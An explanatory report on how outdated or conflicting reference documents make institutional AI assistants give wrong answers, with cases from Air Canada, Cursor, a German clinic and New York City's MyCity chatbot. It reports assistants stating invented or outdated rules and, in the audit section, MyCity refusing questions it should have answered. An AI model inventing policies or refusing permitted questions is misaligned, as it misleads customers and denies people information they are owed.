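# When the documents an institution's AI relies on are out of date or contradict each other

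## How an institutional assistant uses documents, and how the documents go wrong

An institutional assistant is an AI system that answers questions from the public, students or staff on behalf of an organisation. Airlines, city governments, colleges and legal publishers all run them. Each one uses a large language model, a program that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has trained on a very large amount of text. The organisation that deploys the model, its operator, gives it instructions and a set of reference documents. These are the policies, guidance, web pages and prepared answers that the operator tells the model to treat as authoritative.

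This arrangement lets a general-purpose model answer questions about one shop's delivery charges or one college's enrolment deadlines, but the answers are only as good as the documents, which go out of date. A stale document was correct when written but no longer applies. Often a later rule, version or ruling has replaced it while the old text stays in circulation.

### From a decision to an answer

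In an invented example, an online lamp shop gives customers 60 days to return a purchase for a refund. On 2 March the managers decide to cut the window to 30 days for all orders from 1 April. A staff member publishes a revised returns page on 3 April, and the assistant's software copies it on 8 April. On 25 May a customer asks the assistant whether she can still return a lamp she bought on 10 April. The correct answer is no, because 45 days have passed and her window closed on 10 May.

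The model can get a number from two places. One is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without seeing a document. This knowledge is held in the model's parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The parameters stay fixed after training, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* how the knowledge in them gradually goes out of date. The knowledge cutoff is the last date the training data covers. If the shop's model has a cutoff in the previous December, its memory cannot contain the change, though it may well contain the old 60-day page.

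The assistant's other source is the shop's own documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages.

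The lamp shop's system would work in much the same way. Before any customer arrives, software splits the shop's pages into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Passages and vectors together form the index, the searchable copy of the documents that the assistant consults in place of the originals. When a question comes in, the software converts that into a vector too and ranks the passages by how well they match it. In the version that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of retrieving passage *z* for question *x* follows the rule

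*p*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*) )

where **d**(*z*) is the passage's vector, **q**(*x*) is the question's, and the product between them is large when the two point the same way. The software takes the few highest-ranking passages (five or ten in the original system) and pastes them in beside the question. The model then writes its reply from the whole.

That formula doesn't take into account a passage's date or the authority of whoever wrote it. Zhou and colleagues add a keyword score, which depends on how often the question's words occur in a passage, how rare those words are and how long the passage is. This score doesn't use the date either. An operator can add a date filter, but the basic search finds text about refund windows without checking whether it still applies. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, therefore compute separate scores for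 how closely a passage matches the question and for its factual consistency.

Lewis and colleagues presented the index as a way to fix a model's outdated knowledge. They replaced their system's 2016 copy of Wikipedia with a 2018 copy, which updated its answers about world leaders without any new training. The lamp shop's assistant also answers from an index, so its answers depend on whoever edits the shop's pages and whoever keeps the index up to date.

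### Where the old number gets in

The simplest failure is a page that nobody updated. The managers made their decision in a meeting and a memo went to the warehouse, but the returns page still lists 60 days. The software then copies the page correctly, the search finds the right passage, and the model accurately repeats the outdated number. A shop of any size will also have the number elsewhere, perhaps in a list of frequently asked questions and a guide for gift buyers, and the person who corrects the returns page may not know about the gift guide. Whether these pages get corrected depends largely on whether each has a document owner, a named person or team responsible for its accuracy and review.

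The person who notices the error may also be unable to fix it. Intercom, which sells a customer-support assistant called Fin, makes copied web pages read-only inside its product, according to Sher's *Sync and manage websites*. Staff have to correct the page on the website itself, which a different team manages in many organisations.

Even if the shop rewrites the page, the index holds the old text until the software copies the new version, which vendors call syncing. AWS's *Sync a data source*, the instructions for an Amazon document-search service, says an operator must sync each time they add, change or remove a file. Intercom usually re-syncs automatically every week, according to Sher, though an operator can start a sync by hand at any time. A staff moderator answering Ghode (2025) on Microsoft's question forum said that websites feeding Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building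 assistants, re-sync about every 24 hours.

A scheduled refresh can also run on time without updating any entries. In the product that Sanity's *Keep a Knowledge Base current* describes, the refresh compares the website with the last build and lists the changes needed, but the entries stay the same until someone applies them. Some systems also save search results for reuse, and *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) warns that a saved result can match a new question well but be stale because the page has since changed. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) documents that even assistants that search the live web can give stale answers.

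A subtler problem arises when the index holds both the new page and the old one. For example, the web team may have published the new terms at a new address and left the old address working. Intercom's software drops a page whose content is identical to another's, but these two pages differ by a number. Version histories can have the same effect. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that a search system which indexes everything in storage may bring up superseded versions alongside current ones.

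The search has no good way to choose between two versions of a policy. "You have 60 days to return your purchase" and "You have 30 days to return your purchase" have almost the same vector, and both are close to the customer's question. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, considers the obvious fix of having the software delete a stored statement when it notices that a new one contradicts it. Similarity is a poor guide to contradiction, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does, so a contradiction can look more like the original than a paraphrase would. *StaleBench* (2026) identifies the same difficulty, because overwriting the old version works only if the system can tell that both statements describe the same fact.

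Yadav, whose company sells a product for this problem, proposes storing each fact under its subject and relation (here, the shop and its refund window) and retiring the old value when a different one arrives for the same pair. This works well for facts with a single, clear value. But the method goes by the order in which documents arrive, so if someone uploads an old leaflet in June, its 60-day rule replaces the current one.

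Many operators write fixed replies to common questions to control the wording, and these replies need their own upkeep. Sher explains in *Using Fin AI Agent with Custom Answers* that Intercom's version does not draw on the public help pages at all, so correcting the returns page leaves such a reply unchanged. The fixed reply may also take precedence over the corrected page. Microsoft describes document search as an option when a question does not trigger a configured topic, so a customer whose question does trigger one may never get an answer from the new page. SiteGPT, a small chatbot vendor, tells its customers to review prepared responses whenever their policies change.

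Automatic updating helps, but it can leave outdated answers in place. Microsoft's *Use smart URL refresh with a project* describes a tool that turns a web page into question-and-answer pairs. When an operator refreshes the source, the tool adds pairs for new content and deletes pairs whose answer has disappeared from the page, but it keeps any old pair that staff have edited by hand. An employee at the lamp shop who added a friendly closing line to the 60-day answer has unintentionally protected it from deletion, so the refreshed set contains both that answer and the new 30-day one.

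The last source of error is the model's memory. A setting in Copilot Studio lets an assistant use "general knowledge", Microsoft's term for what the model learned in training. According to a Microsoft support article, an assistant with the setting on uses both the documents and the model's memory, and falls back on memory when the documents yield no answer. If the returns page failed to copy during the last sync, the customer could get a number from the model's training data instead. Switching the setting off may not be enough, since another Microsoft support article covers assistants that still seem to mix learned knowledge into their answers after the operator has disabled it.

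### When the old rule is still the right one

A second customer writes on 25 May about a lamp he bought on 28 March, 58 days earlier. The old 60-day rule covers all orders up to 31 March, so he can have his refund. Every document has a validity period, the dates between which its content applies, and this can differ from the date it was written. The last customers under the old rule can return goods until 30 May. If the shop deletes all mention of that rule on 1 April, the assistant will give this man a wrong answer from an up-to-date page.

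As Yadav recounts, database designers have long handled such cases by tracking both valid time, when a fact is true, and transaction time, when someone records it. The 30-day rule becomes valid on 1 April, reaches the website on 3 April and the index on 8 April. During that week the assistant quotes the old terms to new customers, even though nobody has forgotten anything. A "last edited" date gives only the transaction time. The assistant needs a sentence that ties each window to its order dates, close enough to the numbers that the software keeps them all in the same passage when it splits the page.

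### Three failures behind the same wrong sentence

Suppose the assistant tells the first customer that she has 60 days. The answer looks the same to her whatever caused it, but how to fix it depends on the cause.

An error may come from a disagreement between a document and the model's memory. For example, the passage the model is given has 30 days, its memory has 60, and it answers 60. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this a context-memory conflict, where "context" means everything the model receives along with the question. The paper names two main causes, misinformation and outdated training data. The document can also be outdated while the model's memory is current, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often the model follows the document in that case.

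Alternatively, the search has returned both the old page and the new one, which disagree, and the model has used the old one. Xu and colleagues call this an inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists outdated retrieved documents, noise and deliberate misinformation among its causes. The conflict need not involve the model's memory. Most shops are too small for a model to have learned anything definite about their refund terms, so their problem is entirely in the index. Both of these disagreements are knowledge conflicts.

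In the remaining case, the model receives the correct document, has no competing source for the number, and still contradicts the document. It might take "60 days" from the next line, which concerns exchanges, or drop the condition about order dates. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) classifies output that departs from the given input as hallucination, separate from knowledge conflict. The returns page has no error to correct here, though clearer wording might help.

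An operator who looks only at the reply and the correct passage cannot tell whether the model's memory or a misreading produced the mistake. If the model answers "60 days" again when asked the same question with no documents attached, memory is the likelier source. One trial is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers from memory when the same question is worded differently, as Xu and colleagues point out.

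An assistant can also be wrong when its sources don't conflict. If the only page in the index wrongly gives 60 days, and the model's memory either matches it or contains nothing on the subject, a system that checks for disagreement will find none.

### Documents that set rules and documents that report them

When a document and the model's memory disagree, how much the memory should count depends on the kind of document. The lamp shop's returns policy sets a rule. The window is 30 days because the shop has declared it to be, so there is no separate fact for the policy to get wrong. The same web page may also report what consumer law requires when a lamp arrives broken. The shop's staff wrote that paragraph to summarise a legislature's rule, so it can be wrong from the first day or become wrong when the law changes.

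The model's memory deserves almost no weight against the shop's own policy. Anything the model learned about the refund window came from earlier copies of the page, other people's descriptions of it, or the habits of other shops, and none of these can overrule the shop, even if its policy is unusual. Memory deserves some weight only because the indexed copy may be out of date. If the index gives 60 days and the model remembers 30, the training data may have included a newer version of the page than the indexed one. This is weak evidence, since the shop could have gone back to 60 days after the training cutoff, and only the shop can confirm its current policy.

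The model's memory is more credible when it contradicts the paragraph on consumer law, because the training data probably included sources independent of the shop, such as the statute, government guidance and news reports. How much more credible depends on dates. Suppose a help page for the shop's staff gives the legal minimum wage, the legislature raised the wage in 2024, and the model's training data runs to the end of 2025. If the help page dates from 2022, the model's memory is probably right. But if the wage rose again in July 2026 and the shop revised its page a week later, the page is right and the model's memory is out of date.

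The shop's own pages also differ in whether they set a rule or report it. The gift guide only summarises the returns policy, so the policy is better evidence of the rule, even though the same company wrote both. Whether a customer can hold the shop to what the gift guide says is a legal question. The policy itself can only set rules that the shop has the power to set. If the law guarantees customers a longer period for broken goods, the shop's policy cannot shorten it.

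An assistant weighing a report against its memory needs the report's age, which the index may not preserve. Sher explains that in Intercom's product, the "last update" on a web page's record is the time of its last sync, so a help page unchanged since 2022 can carry a date from last week.

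## Air Canada: a chatbot and a web page that disagreed

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on whether a customer can hold a business to its assistant's wrong answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot, even though the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. In the reply, the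 words "bereavement fares" linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the airline excluded requests made after the journey.

Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day and the return ticket on 16 November, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for weeks, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim.

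### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to prove five things: that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

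The tribunal found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care because he was its customer. The second element needed little discussion, since the chatbot's reply contradicted the page it linked to and an airline representative had called the reply misleading.

On negligence, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found the fourth element met for much the same reason, since Moffatt had no way of knowing which part of the site was right. On the loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and found that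 Moffatt's persistent attempts to get the refund supported this.

Air Canada also argued, more broadly, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the decision, the phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of what this argument amounted to, though many accounts, such as the law firm McMillan's note *A Word of Caution*, report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot that. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

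### What the airline had to pay

An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. The airline offered no other figure, so the tribunal used this one, added the taxes and charges Moffatt would have paid anyway, and calculated that the two flights should have cost $979.48. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88 in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

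The decision contains two small arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which total $1,640.36. The reduced outward fare, with $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax, is $464.23, but the decision lists it as $474.23. The correct difference is $670.88.

The payment was compensation for wrong information. Rivers did not find that the chatbot's reply had changed the fare rules or become part of the contract. The reply misstated a rule that the airline had set elsewhere, and the airline was liable for the error. The ruling did not remove the exclusion for requests made after travel, which is still on Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page.

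### Why the chatbot was wrong

The tribunal's decision doesn't support the common claim that an AI system made up a refund policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers made no finding about how the wrong text got into its answer. Yet the headline of Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, another law firm's note, describes the chatbot as "fabricating" the policy, and Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, repeats the claim that an AI chatbot told customers about a policy that didn't exist.

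It seems unlikely that a language model made up the chatbot's answer. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson who said the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, though nobody tested that statement as evidence. McMillan suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prepared replies. If so, the cause could have been an "inaccurate or outdated script".

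Air Canada once had a policy similar to the one in the reply. According to an older CTV News guide to bereavement fares, the airline gave refunds after travel on international flights if customers applied within 90 days of the death. A copy of the airline's terms on a frequent-flyer forum, titled *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?*, has the same deadline. In *Bereavement Fare*, on the same forum, JB0591 (2017) thanked the airline for applying the discount after a journey.

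The chatbot's reply only partly matches the old policy. The old deadline ran from the death, while the chatbot's ran from the date of the ticket, and the old scheme covered international flights, while Moffatt flew within Canada. Someone may have carelessly shortened an old rule and then left it in place when the policy changed, or may equally have written the reply wrongly from the start. Only the airline's records of who wrote the text, and when, could show which happened.

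### What follows for document owners

Moffatt did not need to show why the chatbot's text was wrong, and having the correct policy on another page did not excuse the airline. Thompson, a partner at the law firm Dentons, likewise concludes that a company cannot make up for a chatbot's inaccurate summary by linking to the real policy. A link helps customers who follow it, but the company is still answerable to those who don't.

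A document owner therefore has to be responsible for every reply that describes the policy, including prepared answers. Complaints also need to reach the owner. Air Canada's representative recognised the discrepancy within three days of receiving the screenshot, but Moffatt had already bought both tickets by then.

Records of a chatbot's upkeep could also matter in court. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision contains so little on why Air Canada was negligent, and suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot. On that view, a company could give a wrong answer without being negligent, and a dated record of who reviewed a reply would be useful evidence, but Air Canada supplied nothing like it.

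### How far the ruling reaches

A tribunal decided *Moffatt* as a small claim, on written submissions and without an oral hearing. The parties have to obey the order, but courts don't have to follow its reasoning. In a message to a mailing list for legal academics, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

The airline also relied on its domestic tariff, which contains its contract terms and was its strongest document, but never supplied the relevant part. Rivers refused to accept the airline's account of contract terms he could not read. Another company might produce a clause that limits its liability, and the decision leaves open whether that would work.

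The effect of disclaimers is also unsettled. According to Sookman, Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any website terms. Sookman asks in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system's advice when people know such systems can be unreliable. If it is not, a prominent warning could defeat the fourth element. McMillan recommends warnings but cautions that they may not fully protect a company. The next section describes what happened when New York City put warnings on its own chatbot.

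### A policy that no document contained

In April 2025 an AI support assistant did invent a policy. Users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When one user emailed support, the assistant replied under the name "Sam". eWeek quotes the reply as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that he blamed the logouts on a fault in how the software managed login sessions.

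Updating documents would not have fixed Cursor's error, because there was no old login rule to remove. Air Canada's staff could compare the chatbot's reply with the bereavement page and see that they differed, but a review of Cursor's help pages might have found nothing wrong. A page stating that customers may use several devices could have given the assistant something to answer from, but reviewing the assistant's replies is the surer safeguard. In this case, customers caught the error. Goldman reports that some of them cancelled their subscriptions, so the company lost business over the false statement even without a lawsuit.

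### Rulings and guidance since *Moffatt*

A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW published online, concerns a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The clinic's chatbot told a user that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

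The clinic argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web texts and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that these contained no false statements about the two men's qualifications. If the clinic's account is right, its documents were correct and the chatbot's answers departed from them. The court still held the clinic responsible, reasoning that the clinic controlled the chatbot and had shown this after the complaint by adding an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers.

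The clinic also argued that consumers know AI systems make mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court found no evidence that consumers are generally this cautious. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the Hamm judgment consistent with *Moffatt* and suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Strict liability describes Hamm better than *Moffatt*, because Rivers applied a negligence test, though he needed little evidence to find it met. Hamm applied a German statute on unfair competition, so the two decisions are more alike in their result than in their legal basis. The court ordered the clinic to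 stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs for the warning letter. It allowed a further appeal, and in June a legal summary by MME (2026) described the judgment as not yet final.

Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), also rejected links as a defence. On 28 May it granted an interim order against Google, whose AI search summaries had associated a publishing group with scams. Google argued that the links let readers see and check its sources. The court replied that liability for a statement does not normally disappear because readers could disprove it by reading further. The case is only a partial parallel to an airline misdescribing its own fares, because it concerned a company's reputation and the linked pages did not support some of the claims. The judges also noted that the summaries contained no warning about unreliable content, so it is unclear how much a clear warning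 would have helped Google.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes a position close to Rivers's. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. One of its examples is an agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy. The CMA advises businesses to have someone with suitable experience review conversations regularly, and to correct prompts and workflows quickly. Companies that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

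DLA Piper had found no comparable American ruling by June 2026. In 2025, California passed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault.

In January 2026 China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of an AI app. The user had asked the app about a university in June 2025, and it gave details of a campus that did not exist. Sixth Tone reports that when he produced evidence of the mistake, the app offered compensation and suggested that he sue at that court. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the app's promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the developer, because an AI system cannot act as its agent. The user had to show that the developer was at fault, and an error alone was not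 enough. Liang adds that Chinese courts have looked favourably on developers that give conspicuous warnings and use safeguards such as retrieval-augmented generation.

Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the company behind it was liable. This may largely be because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer about to buy a ticket, while the Hangzhou app was answering a general question about a university that its company didn't run.

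## New York City's MyCity chatbot: wrong answers about the city's own rules

New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners on 16 October 2023 and took it down a little over two years later. In the meantime, journalists showed that it misstated the city's laws, and city auditors found that it refused questions it should have answered. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, the New York bot mostly dealt with rules its operator had not made, which came from the city council, the state and the federal government.

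The bot was part of MyCity, a website that Mayor Eric Adams's administration was building as a single place to access city services. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office offered business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages, on subjects including how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

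At the launch, Adams argued that a tool that searches the whole internet will pick up misinformation, but that the city could limit its bot to pages it knew to be accurate. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) records his promise that the bot would give "the accurate and correct information". His argument overlooks questions that the pages don't cover. Joseph Jourdan, press secretary at the city's Department of Small Business Services, was more careful, saying in The Riverdale Press' *New York City introduces AI tool to help shops* that the bot would answer any business question "so long as it has that information present".

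### What reporters found in 2024

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the bot with questions a business owner might ask and published the results on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. According to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, the bot replied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that restaurants could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. It also replied that employers need not tell staff about schedule changes and that funeral homes may conceal their prices. All five answers were wrong. When Rosalind Black, a housing lawyer, tried the bot herself, it answered that a landlord may lock out a tenant.

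A week later the bot was still giving wrong answers. *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reported that the bot put the city's minimum wage at $15 an hour, although the wage had been $16 since the start of the year.

An owner who followed this advice could have faced a fine of $750 for a first violation of the cash rule and $1,500 for a third within two years, under the penalty schedule from DCA (2020), the city's consumer agency. The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the bot's answers, but the head of a restaurant association said an owner had already complained to him about them.

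Neither City Hall nor Microsoft, whose cloud service ran the bot, told Allen what was causing the errors. The best evidence would be a record of the passages the software gave the model for each question. According to its notice to users, the city deleted chatbot data within 30 days, except for questions it reviewed. Without that record, the causes have to be inferred from the answers, the dates of the rules and the city's own pages.

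### The tip answer

When The Markup asked whether an employer can take a cut of workers' tips, the bot answered yes. Quartz reported that the answer cited a city page called "Payroll and Tip Reporting".

The current version of NYC Business' *Payroll and Tip Reporting* covers two duties. A large restaurant or bar must file a form with the federal tax authority about its sales and the tips its workers report. A worker who gets $20 or more in tips in a month must tell the employer about all of them. The page does not address whether the employer may keep any of the tips. Section 196-d of the state's Labor Law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of a tip, as Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) pointed out.

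The page is easy to find by mistake because it shares the words "tips", "workers" and "employer" with the question but answers a different one. A model that received this passage had accurate text about tips but no rule on whether an employer can keep them. The honest reply would have been that the page didn't settle the question. Instead, the model treated a duty to tell the employer about tips as a right for the employer to take some.

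New York's tip credit rule may have contributed to the mistake. It lets an employer count part of a worker's tips towards the minimum wage. At the 2026 rates in NYC Business' *Minimum Wage*, a restaurant must pay a tipped food worker at least $11.35 an hour and can count $5.65 in tips to reach the full $17. The restaurant pays less in wages, but the tips still go to the worker. Nolo's *New York Laws for Tipped Employees*, a legal guide, also distinguishes counting tips from taking them. A model could confuse the two if it had learned about tip credits in training, or if the search had also returned a passage about them.

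Misreading is therefore the most likely immediate cause, and a missing page probably made it possible. If the search had returned a passage stating the section 196-d rule, the model's input would have included the correct answer. An outdated page is an unlikely cause, because a duty to report tips never gave employers a right to keep them.

The citation also made the error harder to catch. A restaurant owner who followed the link about tips would have found an official page that neither confirmed nor contradicted the answer, whereas Air Canada's link led to the correct policy.

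### Cash, vouchers and the minimum wage

The cash rule took effect in November 2020, almost three years before the bot's launch. The city also had an accurate description of it online, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*. But according to its page, the chatbot relied on information published by a different agency, Small Business Services. The most likely cause of the error is that the bot's sources had no page on the rule. An outdated page is less likely, because before the law existed the city had little reason to write that shops could refuse cash.

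The wording of the bot's answer about cash also suggests that the model found no rule in its passages and reported that no rule exists. The bot replied that there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash". It also told The Markup that no regulations covered notice of schedule changes, and told Black that there were "no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord could charge. Limiting a bot to accurate pages doesn't prevent this error, and may make it more common, because the model sees less of the law.

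The voucher answer is harder to explain. According to Quartz, the city's website stated that discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008, so an outdated page is very unlikely to be the cause. The rule concerns housing and may have been missing from a collection written for small businesses. In that case the model probably answered from what it had learned in training, and in many other parts of the United States landlords can legally refuse vouchers. The model could also have mistaken an exception for the rule, because the New York rule has an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

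The repeated tests don't settle the question either. Ten Markup staffers asked the voucher question and all ten got the wrong answer, although the bot had earlier given a colleague the right one. Quartz's test produced an answer that contradicted the one in The Markup's report. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same passages can produce different replies.

Of the bot's wrong answers, the one about the minimum wage is the most likely to have come from out-of-date text. Its figure of $15 was correct when the bot launched and wrong from 1 January 2024. Perhaps nobody had updated the city's page, or the index still held the old copy. The model could also have produced the number from its training data, since the first version of the bot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained before the increase. The page now gives the 2026 rate and refers businesses to the state's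 labor department, which administers the wage rules. If someone found a copy of the page from early 2024 and it already gave $16, that would point to the index or the model as the source of the error.

Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024) found a similar error. Businesses had been required since that February to post an item's full price, including any credit-card surcharge, but in April the bot said they were not. The collection may have held an outdated page on surcharges or no page at all.

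### Warnings and upgrades

Before The Markup's investigation, the chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. Within days of publication, the city replaced this with a more prominent warning. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the new text called the bot "a beta product" and told users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot answered yes.

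In Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the technology office, defended the bot by pointing out that the site disclosed the risks and encouraged people to double-check. But the bot often gave no links, and the link under the tip answer didn't help. The warning also undercut much of what the city had offered, because an owner who asks whether a shop may refuse cash is asking for legal advice. Andrew Rigie, the head of the restaurant association, told Allen that having to consult lawyers about each answer "defeats the purpose".

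A general warning is reasonable for errors nobody has found yet. But by 29 March the city knew of specific errors, and it could have written a fixed reply for each or added the missing page to the index. Entrepreneur found on 5 April that the city had corrected some of them. The cash answer was still wrong that day, a week after The Markup published it.

The city then adjusted the chatbot's instructions several times in April and moved it to newer OpenAI models in May and June, according to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. The report's list of the year's work on the chatbot doesn't include adding or correcting source pages, though staff may have done so without recording it there. A stronger model is less likely to misread a page about tip reporting, but it is no better at finding a cash rule that isn't in its collection, and it will still repeat an old wage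 from an outdated page.

Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, defended the upgrade at a council hearing in September 2024. Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez told him that people had received inaccurate answers to basic questions about permits as recently as the week before. Fraser replied that his office had looked up every time users had asked the questions in the press reports, and that errors beyond the reported cases were rare, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Because that check covered only the questions in the press reports, it could not reveal errors on other questions.

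### Who was responsible for what

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which Fraser led, ran the bot and bought the technology. Small Business Services supported the business site's content, according to the compliance report. Other agencies made or enforced many of the rules it described, including the state's labor department for wages and the city's consumer agency for cash. The consumer agency had the correct page on the cash rule, but the bot used another agency's pages.

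Fraser told the council that city staff and contractors had built the bot together, led by his office. Rakesh Malhotra, a co-founder of the software firm Nuvalence, said at a panel in March 2024 that his company had worked on it with Small Business Services. Microsoft supplied the cloud service. For MyCity as a whole, the technology office hired about 50 vendors under more than 120 agreements and spent over $100 million.

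This division of work leaves a gap in responsibility for keeping the index in line with the law. Fraser described a dedicated team that refined what the bot learned from, but neither the compliance report nor the later audit identifies anyone responsible for telling that team when a law changed or checking that the 2,000 pages covered the laws owners would ask about. Kevin Kim, the commissioner of Small Business Services, knew about the Air Canada case and told the March panel, "That can't happen to government," shortly before The Markup published its tests.

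### The Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published a review of MyCity on 30 December 2025. In March 2025 the technology office had added articles from 311, the city's general information service, so the bot was supposed to answer questions about subjects such as parking and rubbish collection as well as business.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that refusals had become a large part of the problem. In one weekly report from the summer of 2025, the technology office analysed 48 questions that the bot should have answered. The bot had not answered 23 of them, including one asking who the mayor was and five about childcare. The office had selected these questions for analysis, so the result doesn't mean that the bot refused half of all questions.

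The auditors also asked whether a restaurant could put out its rubbish five feet from its property line. The bot replied, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics," but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. It refused a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered one about a "5 year old kid", and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors warned that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

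A missing page can't explain why the bot refused the question about rubbish, since it answered in full on the second attempt. The wording of the refusal suggests that some step in the software classified the question as off-topic. Fraser had told the council that the city had added controls for questions outside the bot's scope. Such controls prevent some false answers but also block correct ones if they are too strict.

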